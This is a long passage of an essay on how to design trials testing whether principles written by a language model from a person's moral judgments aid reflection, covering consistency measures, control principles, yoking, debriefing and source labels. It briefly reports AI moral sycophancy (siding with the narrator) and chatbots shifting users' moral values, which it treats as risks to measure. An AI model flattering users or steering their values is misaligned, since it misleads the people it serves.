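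Language models can also become more consistent without judging better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments it had scored itself. Switching the order of the options in ambiguous moral dilemmas reversed 14.3% of its verdicts before this training and 6.6% afterwards. But its rate of moral sycophancy, which here means siding with the narrator whichever party tells the story, barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%, and its acceptance of the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%.

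*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), by contrast, links greater coherence in language models to greater accuracy and truthfulness. The two results are compatible. If most of a person's judgments are sound and the errors are scattered, making the judgments coherent will tend to remove errors. But if the coherence comes from an outside rule, the same process may remove sound judgments, and the coherence score can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

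### Violations of transitivity

If Ana would treat Omar before Pia, and Pia before Quentin, then she should treat Omar before Quentin. Choosing Quentin over Omar would make a cycle, a *violation of transitivity*. Her 20 cases can't reveal one unless the same patients appear in several of them, so researchers need a separate set. With five patients there are ten possible pairings and ten possible groups of three. In any group of three without a cycle, exactly one patient wins against both others, which gives a quick way to count:

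violations = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all patients

Here n is the number of patients and w is the number of pairings a patient wins. If Ana's five patients win 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 pairings, she has 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1 violation. If they win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, she has none. A person who tossed a coin for every pairing would average 2.5 violations.

Ranking patients on any single scale, whether years of life or the alphabetical order of their surnames, removes every transitivity violation. If the mismatched principle is a rule of this kind, a participant who adopts it immediately becomes perfectly transitive. Having zero violations is therefore even weaker evidence of reflection than good matched-pair consistency, although a sharp rise in violations would suggest that the feedback had confused people.

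### Orderly choices from an arbitrary start

Memory can also make choices consistent. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), point out that a person who remembers every earlier choice and accepts transitivity will never violate it, even without settled preferences. Their six experiments look for this pattern, mostly in how much people would pay for something or accept to put up with it.

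In one experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to go through with a purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet the digits had almost no effect on the order in which students valued the products. More than 95% priced the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

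Familiar products have market prices that people may half remember, so the next experiment used an annoying noise. The 132 participants first heard a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. Some then answered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others answered whether they would for 50 cents, and the rest skipped this question. Over nine rounds, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 50-cent group wanted 59.6 cents on average, and the 10-cent group wanted 39.8. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the ratios between their prices for the three durations were about the same. The two groups' prices did not converge over the nine rounds.

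A researcher who saw only one of these groups would find sensible, regular prices and might conclude that they reflected a stable valuation. Comparing the groups shows that the starting point for the prices came from a question the experimenter happened to ask. Similarly, after Ana reads a principle, all her later judgments could follow sensibly from it, even though she might just as easily never have seen it.

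Another of the experiments tested whether later prices undo the effect of the first. Ariely and colleagues played 44 students three different sounds, asking some about 10 cents, then 50, then 90, and others about the same amounts in reverse order. For the last sound, those who began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who began with 90 asked for 63, even though the first group had just been asked about 90 cents and the second about 10. If principles behave like prices, showing Ana a rival rule after she has revised her judgments may not undo the effect of the first rule.

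The effect had limits even in the original experiments, where the starting amount didn't change how people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus. But the effect also appeared when no money was involved. In the last experiment, 59 people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. Those whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those whose question mentioned three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

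Later attempts to repeat these results found much weaker effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis ran versions of the product experiment with students in a laboratory. In the first version, correlations between the random number and the stated price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, where the original study had reported 0.32 to 0.52. They found no effect for lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment with 116 people. The 50-cent group asked for about 29% more than the 10-cent group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original experiment had found a difference of 50%. They caution that theirs was one small experiment and that its margin of error probably overlaps with the original's, though nobody can check this properly because the original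 data are lost.

I would therefore not rely on the size of the original effects. But a person's choices can still be coherent whether or not their starting point was arbitrary, so coherence can't show whether it was. There is some direct evidence on how often moral judgments start arbitrarily. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups hypothetical moral scenarios in different orders. The order shifted judgments about equally in all three groups and substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the scenario, but this didn't reduce the effects.

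This is a problem for retention too. If the order of the 20 cases shaped Ana's first judgments, then by keeping 16 of those judgments she is partly preserving the effects of an arbitrary order. Researchers can at least shuffle the cases for each participant and check how much the initial judgments depend on the order. If they depend on it heavily, a low retention score is less worrying.

### Pull toward the model

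The measures so far leave out the most obvious suspect, the model's own opinion. To include it, researchers count how often each participant's judgments agree with the model's lean:

pull toward the model = (agreement after − agreement before, with principle) − (agreement after − agreement before, control)

If agreements rise from 11 to 14 in the group that saw principles and from 11 to 11.5 in the control group, the pull is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 judgments, or 12.5 percentage points.

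Here a rise in agreement with the model is a bad sign, but it can have an innocent cause. If the model reads every age correctly, anyone who stops misreading ages will agree with it more. Some changes are also ambiguous, because the model's lean and Ana's principle often give the same answer. If they give the same answer in 15 of the 20 cases, a change toward that answer could be due to either, so experimenters should count the other five cases separately. Even that count will miss some of the model's influence if its lean had already shaped her principle. To establish that the change depends on the model, experimenters need to give similar people principles from a different model.

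A pull of zero can also mislead if a model pushes different people in different directions. The persuasive chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* had a similar effect on ratings of different events. Events that participants had rated low for immorality rose from 3.19 to 4.44 on the nine-point scale, while events they had rated high fell from 7.49 to 7.10. Averaging the two sets gives a rise of about 0.4 points, which hides the fall in one set and understates the rise in the other.

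For Ana's group, fit is nearly worthless without a measure of retention, preferably weighted by confidence, because adopting a stranger's rule can produce the same final fit. Matched-pair consistency needs to include pairs in which the verdict should change. Both combinations also need a measure of pull, because people could keep their firm judgments and become more consistent on fresh cases while resolving every doubtful case the way the model would. The best evidence that AI helps people reflect is a gain over the control group in consistency on fresh cases, with few confident judgments lost and little pull in cases where the model's lean and the person's principle disagree; transitivity adds little to this evidence.

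### Differences between people

Suppose Ana and a participant named Carl disagree about eight of the 20 cases. The model shows both of them the same rule, which matches Ana's judgments in four of the eight and Carl's in the other four. Each changes their judgment in the four cases where it conflicts with the rule. Each has now gained four matches with the rule and kept 80% of their initial judgments, and the two agree about all 20 cases.

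Nothing in either person's scores for fit and retention would raise an alarm, so researchers have to measure the group. A simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen participants disagree about a case. If a share p of a large group chooses one patient and the rest choose the other:

chance of disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

The chance that two randomly chosen people disagree about a case is 48% if the group splits 60–40 and 32% if it splits 80–20. Researchers can average this chance over all the cases and compare the change with the control group's. A model can pull a group toward its view without changing the chance of disagreement. If the share of people who agree with the model rises from 40% to 60%, that chance is still 48%. Rahman and colleagues found a common shift in values of this kind, since they detected no convergence in participants' values or in the advice participants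 wrote.

People bring different commitments to the cases, so reflection that is faithful to those commitments should usually leave them with different views. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a community in which every member is certain to reach an equilibrium. Even under numerous constraints on how the members deliberated, it was surprisingly hard to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria. If a few hundred people read principles from one language model and end up with two or three positions among them, reflection alone is unlikely to explain the result.

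Some convergence is legitimate, though. Beisbart and colleagues worked through four sets of initial commitments. Three led to the same best position, and the fourth led to a tie between that position and another. People will also agree more after correcting ages they misread, because some of their disagreement was only error. It therefore makes sense to look most closely at judgments that people held confidently about cases they had read correctly, where a loss of disagreement has fewer innocent explanations.

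Agreement is not evidence that people have found the right answer, either. Ariely and colleagues also had 53 students, in groups of six to eight, bid against each other for payment to hear the noise. Some groups started at 10 cents and the others at a dollar. Bids drew closer together within seven of the eight groups, but the 10-cent and one-dollar groups stayed far apart, so the amounts people converged on depended on an arbitrary starting price.

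A high chance of disagreement can also mislead, since people who answer at random disagree half the time. Researchers can check for this by comparing each person's final judgments with their own initial judgments and with everyone else's initial judgments. Ana's final judgments match 80% of her own first answers. If they match 55% of the average participant's first answers, her views are still recognisably her own, but if they match 78%, very little about her views is particular to her after the feedback.

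## Mismatched, random and generic principles as controls

Unlike someone who only rereads the cases, Ana read a moral rule, and that rule came from her own judgments. Perhaps any sensible rule would have made her more consistent. To test whether the rule's origin mattered, researchers can give some participants a substitute rule, present it just as they would a real induced principle, and compare the groups.

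### Four substitutes for Ana's principle

| Principle | Example | Initial judgments it fits | What a better result for Ana's own principle would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own | Treat the patient who would lose the most years of life | 14 of 20 | |
| Another participant's | Treat the patient who has waited longer | 9 of 20 | The match with her judgments matters |
| Random | Treat the patient with more dependants, unless the other lives much farther away | 11 of 20 | Reading any definite rule is not enough |
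| Generic | Treat the patient who is more likely to recover | 13 of 20 | A personal rule adds something to a popular one |
| Reversed | Treat the patient who would lose the fewest years of life | 6 of 20 | She doesn't follow every rule that carries her name |

The easiest control to make is a mismatched principle, which is another participant's principle, as in the earlier examples. The extracting model already writes one for every participant. It describes a real person's judgments, so it usually sounds like something a person could believe.

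A simple computer program can write the random rule without a language model. It picks a feature of the cases, such as age or waiting time, and the direction in which that feature should count. Six features give 12 rules, and adding an exception about one of the other five features, in either direction, gives another 120. Each participant should get a separately drawn rule, since any single rule might be unusually attractive or silly. *The Potential of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based Neurofeedback* describes a similar proposal for neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own brain activity and try to change it. Researchers would randomly assign control participants to different brain targets, so that effects specific to any one target may average out.

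Some of the 132 rules will be ones that hardly anybody holds, such as treating the patient with the worse chance of recovery. Removing them makes the rest more believable, but it also builds common moral opinion into a control that was meant to exclude it. If researchers remove some, outsiders should choose which ones before the trial starts.

A generic principle can be vague or definite. A vague one, such as "Consider each patient's needs and circumstances," is acceptable to everyone but doesn't settle any case, so researchers can't score how well it fits a person's judgments. They can still use it to measure how much people's views change when they merely feel understood. To find a definite principle, researchers can ask a separate group which rules they accept and use the most popular one. If that rule fits 13 of Ana's judgments and her own principle fits 14, her own has very little room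 to do better, and a tool that gave everyone the same rule might work about as well.

Reversing a principle usually means changing one word, here "most" to "fewest". If a rule picks one of the two patients in every case, its opposite fits exactly the judgments that the original missed. Ana made six such judgments.

### How readily people accept the wrong description

A trial needs a generic principle because people easily mistake general statements for descriptions of themselves. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, tested this on the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They filled in a questionnaire on topics such as hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later each received the same typed personality sketch with their own name on it. Its 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book, included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

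The students rated how well the sketch revealed their personality on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 4.3, and 34 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4 as a way of revealing personality. Across the class, the number of statements students accepted was not significantly related to how they rated the questionnaire.

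So Ana would probably give the tool a high score for capturing her views, whatever it had shown her. Forer considered overall ratings more misleading than ratings of single statements, which suggests asking Ana about each part of the principle separately. But no student in his experiment received a genuine sketch, so the results can't show whether a genuine one would have scored higher. Most participants in the study by Yun and colleagues preferred the chart of their values based on their own answers, but they had two charts to compare, and Ana has only one principle. But people should be less likely to mistake a generic rule for their own view if it is definite, because a rule like "treat the younger patient" can be plainly wrong about Ana, which most of Forer's vague statements could not be.

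Some people will even accept the opposite of what they have just said. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half of them rated general principles, and the others rated current issues such as government surveillance of email. Before participants turned back to the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper had come off it and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing new wording for two statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. Participants then read three of their answers aloud, including those two, and explained them. Hall and colleagues call the failure to notice such a switch *choice blindness*.

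Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including those they only later said had felt wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was a 1 or a 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice.

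So if Ana fluently explains why the principle is hers, that is weak evidence that it is. A reversed principle can show how many people would explain and defend any principle attributed to them. The rates from the park may be too high for a trial like Ana's, because those participants saw their own rating next to the altered statement, which is good evidence of what they had said. Ana sees a model's guess about 20 answers that she can look up.

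### Whether people change their choices to fit a rule

Accepting a rule doesn't commit anyone to changing a judgment that conflicts with it. The best evidence on whether people change such judgments comes from economics, where the judgments are choices between gambles. Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle* holds that if two gambles pay the same amount in some event, that event should make no difference to which gamble a person chooses. Maurice Allais devised pairs of choices in which many people break this principle, and argued that breaking it can be reasonable.

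In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave such choices to 29 people, showed each person an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. The choices were hypothetical and the group was small, but researchers later repeated the test with 147 people and real money. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 53% switched after reading an argument for it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 36% switched after reading Allais's argument for breaking it. The share of participants who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after the arguments.

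If the researchers had shown only the argument for the principle, and only to people who had broken it, they would have found that half of those people switched to following it, and might have concluded that they were correcting a mistake. The same could happen with Ana's tool, which shows people a rule and points to the judgments that break it. A trial can guard against this by giving people who already follow a principle an equally good argument for departing from it, and counting how many do.

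*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) came closer to Ana's loop by having people choose the rules first. In a laboratory, 110 people, mostly undergraduates, decided whether to let rules choose between lotteries for them. Six were standard rules of rational choice. Under one of these, a person who prefers A to B and B to C would get A over C. Six control rules reversed the conclusion, so the same person would get C. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time.

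They then made 33 lottery choices themselves. People who had accepted a standard rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Afterwards, the participants saw each conflict between a choice and a rule they had accepted, and could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave both unchanged.

| What participants did about a conflict | Standard rules | Control rules |
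|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as people correcting choices they regard as mistakes. The control rules suggest that this doesn't explain all of the 47%, because people also changed their choices to fit a control rule in a fifth of conflicts, though those rules had nothing to recommend them. The few who accepted control rules may have been unusual, but the gap was similar among people who had accepted both a standard rule and its opposite, who changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 40% of conflicts and the control rule in 19%.

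The gap disappeared in an online version with 500 people, which used one standard rule and its opposite. For both rules, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck think online participants paid less attention and answered more erratically. Those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped it in 17%, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. People who changed their choices to fit the standard rule made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped it. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to treat every revision toward a rule as a sign of reflection, especially in a trial that recruits online.

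*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports the criticism that seeing nonsensical control rules may have made the standard rules look better than they otherwise would. Nielsen and Rehbeck used opposites of the standard rules partly because an opposite has the same structure as the original and applies to the same lotteries, but they agree that neutral rules would be preferable where researchers can devise them. Ana's trial can avoid the problem by showing each person only one principle. It should also let people revise all 20 judgments. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't let people revisit choices that already fitted a rule, because they expected the extra screens to tire participants, so their results can't show how often people would have changed those choices.

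### Matching the principles and yoking the participants

A comparison between Ana's principle and a substitute is fair only if the two look alike apart from their source. A longer rule has room for exceptions and may seem more carefully made. A flattering one is easier to accept, as Ben found. To match the principles for plausibility, researchers can ask people outside the trial to rate them without knowing their source, then use substitutes rated about as plausible as the real ones. Every group should also read the same sentence introducing the principle. If only Ana reads "This is the rule behind your answers", the trial also tests the effect of that sentence.

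The tool shouldn't report how well the principle fits. A true score of 9 out of 20 would reveal that the principle is a substitute, and a false score would deceive participants a second time. Neurofeedback researchers handle a related problem by showing control participants someone else's recording. According to *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy*, this gives both groups the same amount of apparent success. That matters because people who think they are doing well are more likely to stay engaged.

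A reversed principle will usually sound less plausible than the original, and so will many random rules. *Yoking* solves this problem for principles that come from other participants. Researchers put people in pairs, say Ana and Carl, and randomly pick one as the source. If they pick Ana, both read the principle that the model wrote from her judgments. Across the trial, the sources and their partners read the same principles, word for word, so the length, tone or plausibility of the texts can't explain a difference between the two groups. The model still writes a principle from Carl's judgments, but the researchers use it only for scoring.

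Yoking can make it hard to keep the experimenters unaware of who is in which group. In *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation*, the control group saw recordings from people outside the study, because using the other group's recordings would have forced that group to go first. A trial like Ana's can avoid this problem by collecting everyone's judgments in one session and showing the principles in a later one.

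Yoking comes from research on learning, where one animal's response produces a reward or a shock and its partner receives the same thing at the same moment, whatever the partner is doing. In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church showed that this design can produce a difference between the groups even when the link between response and consequence has no effect. Some animals react more strongly to the consequence than others. In the experimental group, a strong reaction can change how often the animal responds, and so how often it receives the consequence, but in the yoked group that depends on the partner. Chance determines which animals react strongly, but the resulting differences between the groups don't cancel out, because they tend to go in the same direction.

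The same thing could happen with principles. Suppose half the participants have orderly judgments, from which the model writes a precise principle, and the other half have scattered judgments, from which it writes a vague one. Suppose also that orderly people change four judgments whenever they read a precise principle, no matter whose it is, and that nobody changes anything otherwise. In the group that reads its own principles, every orderly person gets a precise one, so the average is two changes per person. In the yoked group, only half of the orderly people get a precise one, so the average is one change. The trial would appear to show that people's own principles have twice the effect of a stranger's, even though it made no difference whose principle a person read.

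Researchers can remove this difference by measuring how orderly each person's judgments are before the draw, using how well the person's own principle fits them, and then pairing people with similar scores. Both groups in the example would then average two changes.

### When a stranger's principle fits by chance

If paired people are alike in other ways, one person's principle may suit the other too. This kind of overlap seems to have spoiled a yoked trial by Faber, Dankbaar and colleagues (2024), reported in *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*. Sixty-two medical students practised emergency care in a computer game, in pairs from the same university with similar experience. For one student in each pair, the game switched two kinds of extra help on or off depending on how that student had done in the previous scenario. The other student got the same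 help at the same points. The groups showed no discernible differences, and Faber and colleagues think this is because the copied help happened to suit the student who received it in 64.9% of scenarios.

If help that fits by accident works as well as help that fits by design, the groups could differ only in the 35.1% of scenarios where help does not fit by accident. Any benefit of fitted help would then appear at about a third of its real size. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting the benefit would take about eight times as many students (1 ÷ 0.351² ≈ 8.1).

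A principle unrelated to Ana's 20 judgments would fit 14 or more of them about 6% of the time, if each match were like a coin toss. But strangers' principles are related to her judgments, to some extent, because people agree about many cases. If every case splits participants 80–20, two people picked at random give the same verdict in 68% of cases on average, or between 13 and 14 out of 20, so a stranger's principle could fit Ana's judgments almost as well as her own does.

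The remedy is to use cases that divide people and to check the fit before anyone sees a principle. Researchers can score each principle against every participant's initial judgments and allow only pairs in which the borrowed principle fits, say, no more than 10 of the 20 judgments. *Activity or connectivity*, a neurofeedback trial in Huntington's disease, ran a similar check after the study ended and found very little correlation between control participants' own brain signals and the ones they had watched. Checking earlier is safer because researchers can still change the pairs.

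If the match with a person's judgments matters, people whose borrowed principle happens to fit 10 of their judgments should also do better than people whose borrowed principle fits 6. This comparison isn't random, because people with common opinions will tend to get better fits. Researchers should therefore compare people whose judgments are about equally typical.

### When more people reject the substitute

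Choosing pairs with a poor fit creates another difficulty, because people are more likely to reject a principle that contradicts them. *Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Neurofeedback* warns that people who receive someone else's feedback may realise it is unrelated to them and become frustrated. People reading a rule about hospital patients may notice the mismatch sooner, because they can check the rule against their own answers.

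Suppose 80 out of 100 people accept their own principle and 50 out of 100 accept a stranger's. Everyone who accepts a principle changes three judgments, and everyone who rejects it changes none. The average is then 2.4 changes in the first group and 1.5 in the second, only because more people accept their own principle. Higher acceptance is a real advantage of a fitting principle, but it doesn't show that the principle leads those who accept it to change more judgments.

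Comparing only the people who accepted what they read would lose the benefit of the random draw, since the 50 who accepted a stranger's principle may be more obliging than the 80 who accepted their own. Researchers can narrow the gap in acceptance rates beforehand by testing the substitute principles on other people and using those accepted most often. They can also have everyone apply the principle to two practice cases before deciding whether to accept it, so that people who reject it have at least thought about it.

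If a gap remains, researchers can still work out how much it could matter by assuming that anyone who would accept a stranger's principle would also accept their own. Then about 50 of the 80 people who accepted their own principle are comparable to the 50 who accepted a stranger's, but nobody knows which 50. Suppose 40 of the 80 gave matching verdicts in nine of ten pairs of fresh cases, and the other 40 did so in seven. The comparable 50 would average 8.6 pairs if they were the most consistent of the 80, and 7.4 if they were the least consistent. If the people who accepted a stranger's principle averaged 7.2, then people's own principles did better by between 0.2 and 1.4 pairs. If they averaged 7.8 instead, the trial couldn't show which kind of principle helped more.

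The groups also differ in how many judgments people have reason to revise. In the earlier example, Ana's own principle conflicts with six of her judgments, and she changed four of them (67%). The stranger's conflicts with 11, and she changed nine (82%). Comparing only the number of changes would make the stranger's principle look more than twice as powerful. Nielsen and Rehbeck also report revisions as a share of conflicts, and their participants had between zero and 22 opportunities to revise.

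### Influence that the comparison misses

The same model writes Ana's principle and the stranger's. If it tends to give everyone a rule about years of life, the two groups will read similar rules and may both move toward the model's lean. Suppose agreement with the lean rises from 11 judgments to 14 in both groups. The difference between the two rises is zero, so the model appears to have had no influence, even though each group moved by three judgments.

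Random rules are useful controls because their content doesn't come from a language model. If people who read the model's principles move toward its lean and people who read random rules don't, something in the model's principles is responsible. The model shouldn't influence the wording of the random rules either. Researchers can put every principle into one fixed form, such as "Give priority to the patient who...", but they shouldn't ask the model to edit the random rules, since that could reintroduce its preferences. A second model, or a group that sees no principle, can provide a further check.

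Another part of the model's influence doesn't cancel out, so the comparison wrongly attributes it to the person's own views. Two rules fit 14 of Ana's judgments. The model picks the one about years of life, and she accepts it because it fits her so well. A stranger's principle doesn't persuade her in this way. Her own principle could therefore do better than the stranger's partly because a good fit makes the model's pick more persuasive.

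To detect this, the program that writes random rules can search for one that fits Ana's answers as well as the model's principle does. It might find "treat the younger patient". The researchers then randomly assign her one of the two rules to read and look at the four cases in which the rules disagree. If people tend to side with whichever rule they read, the choice of rule determined those judgments, even though both rules fit their original answers equally well.

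### Deception and debriefing

Telling Ana that a stranger's principle explains her answers gives her a false belief about her own values. Researchers can make this less deceptive with an introduction such as "A language model wrote this principle after reading answers to these cases," which is true whether the principle came from her answers or another participant's. This wording could still lead her to conclude wrongly that the principle is hers, and it would be untrue of a random rule. It also changes what the trial tests, since the original tool tells people that the principle is theirs. Researchers can state in the consent form that some participants will read principles that don't come from their own answers, but then people in every group may read more suspiciously.

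Reversed principles need the most care. *Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Neurofeedback* calls reversed feedback unethical for people with hallucinations because it could worsen their distress. A reversed rule about waiting times is unlikely to harm anyone, but being told that they would rather let disabled patients die might upset participants badly, so researchers should leave out reversed rules of that kind.

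Hall and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and written consent from every participant. In the debriefing, they first asked a general question about the questionnaire, then asked whether anything had seemed odd, and only then showed participants how the slip of paper worked. This order lets researchers record suspicion before they reveal the trick. They should ask the same questions of people who read their own principle. Some of those people will be suspicious too, so only the difference between the groups shows whether the substitutes raised suspicion.

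Researchers also need to collect every rating before they explain anything. Forer told his class the truth as soon as he had the papers back, and many students were embarrassed. Three weeks later, he told them he had erased the names from their rating sheets and asked them to write down their ratings from memory. Of the 16 students present who had given the sketch a 5, half remembered a lower rating.

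A debriefing for Ana should tell her whose principle she read, list the judgments she changed next to her original answers, and let her restore any of them. This may not undo every effect, since most buyers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* kept what they had chosen even after a full explanation. Hall and colleagues thought that some of the reversed attitudes might have lasted without a debriefing. Testing this with a delayed retest would mean sending people home misinformed, which seems hard to justify for a reversed principle. Researchers could debrief the reversed-principle group on the same day and give the delayed retest only to the other groups.

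Ana will probably want to see the principle the model wrote from her own answers. If the researchers show it to her, they should also tell her that other rules fit those answers about as well. Otherwise she may leave with another untested belief about her values.

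## Hiding who wrote the principle and what the study expects

Ana reads her principle beneath a sentence about where it came from, and that sentence may affect her as much as the principle does. If it says a language model wrote the principle, she may trust the principle because she thinks AI is impartial, or dismiss it because she thinks a computer shouldn't choose between patients. If it says the principle came from her own answers, she may feel that she has to stand by it. To separate the effect of the stated source from the effect of the principle itself, researchers have to vary each while keeping the other fixed.

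### Crossing the author with the label

Suppose a person, perhaps a graduate student in ethics, also reads Ana's 20 judgments and writes a principle. The researchers show her either this one or the model's. Above it they put one of three labels, crediting an AI, a person or her own answers, or they leave the label out. Two authors and four labelling conditions make eight groups, and a random draw decides which one each participant joins. Imagine that the groups change this many judgments, on average, to fit what they read:

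| Who wrote the principle | Label: AI | Label: a person | Label: your own answers | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| A person | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The principles in each row have the same author, so differences within a row come from the label. Crediting a person instead of an AI adds half a judgment. The model's principles also add half a judgment when compared within a column, where the label is the same and only what the two authors wrote differs.

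A trial that labelled every principle truthfully would include only two of these groups: people who read the model's principle labelled as AI, and people who read the person's principle labelled as a person's. The model's wording is more persuasive, but the AI label makes a principle less persuasive. These effects cancel out, so both groups average 2.0, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it makes no difference who writes the principle.

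The label has the same effect in both rows here, but it might not in a real trial. For example, people might forgive a clumsy rule from a person but not from a machine. Estimating that difference as precisely as the label's effect takes about four times as many participants. The trial should also use several human writers, because one student's habits could be mistaken for a difference between people and models.

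### What source labels have changed

People say they trust moral advice less when they think it comes from an AI. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people read dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, then read a recommendation from an adviser described as human or as AI. The recommendation and its justification were the same either way. People trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice. Even those who agreed with the AI expected to agree with it less in future. But participants gave their own judgment only before they saw the advice, so this study can't show whether the label affected how much the advice changed their judgment.

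In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger for $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice leaned about 13 points further toward the selfish option than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1), but the supposed source made no significant difference to the effect of the advice.

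The effect of the advice differed by about 2 points between the two labels, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction. So the experiment could have missed an effect of the label almost as large as the effect of the advice.

A larger experiment on political opinions gives a more precise estimate. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. People who thought an expert AI model had written the message moved 1.04 points less than people who thought a human expert had, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The label therefore probably matters little here, although the interval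 includes effects as large as about 30% of the average shift.

Both of those experiments used only text from a model. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) tested every combination of author and label, using advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. In the first experiment, 641 people rated texts by humans and by GPT-4 under a human label, an AI label or no label. They rated GPT-4's advice 0.41 standard deviations higher than the humans' advice, and the label had no significant effect. The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page and added an icon. The human label then raised ratings of quality by 0.26 standard deviations, about half the effect of GPT-4's authorship (0.53). Perhaps many people in the first experiment had barely noticed the label.

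Studies of moral advice show a similar pattern. According to The Decoder, the 900 raters in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas slightly higher marks than the advice of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. The raters didn't know who had written what, so the names could not have affected their ratings. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested the effect of showing the names to some of their 642 participants, who also considered dilemmas from the column. Participants who saw both pieces of advice without names found GPT-4's more useful 53.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who saw the names.

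A third group saw no advice and chose the AI only 27.4% of the time. This group said whom they would rather get advice from, while the others said which text was more useful, so the quality of the advice may not explain all of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8%.

Some experiments have found stronger effects. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people were more susceptible to flawed reasoning in comments credited to a human, or to a human with AI assistance.

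Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured, because an AI label often lowers people's ratings of an adviser or a text but has less effect on their own views. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) fits this pattern, since the label made an article seem less accurate to British adults but otherwise had limited effects. *Label Over Logic?* fits least well, because accepting a bad argument involves more than rating its author. Presentation also matters, since people can use the names to settle a close choice when they compare two pieces of advice side by side, as in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, but not when they read a single message.

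In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often said that they distrusted a robot adviser's morals, and that when they agreed with it, they had their own reasons. Such remarks can't show that the advice had no effect on them, which is a reason for Ana's trial to measure judgments as well as trust.

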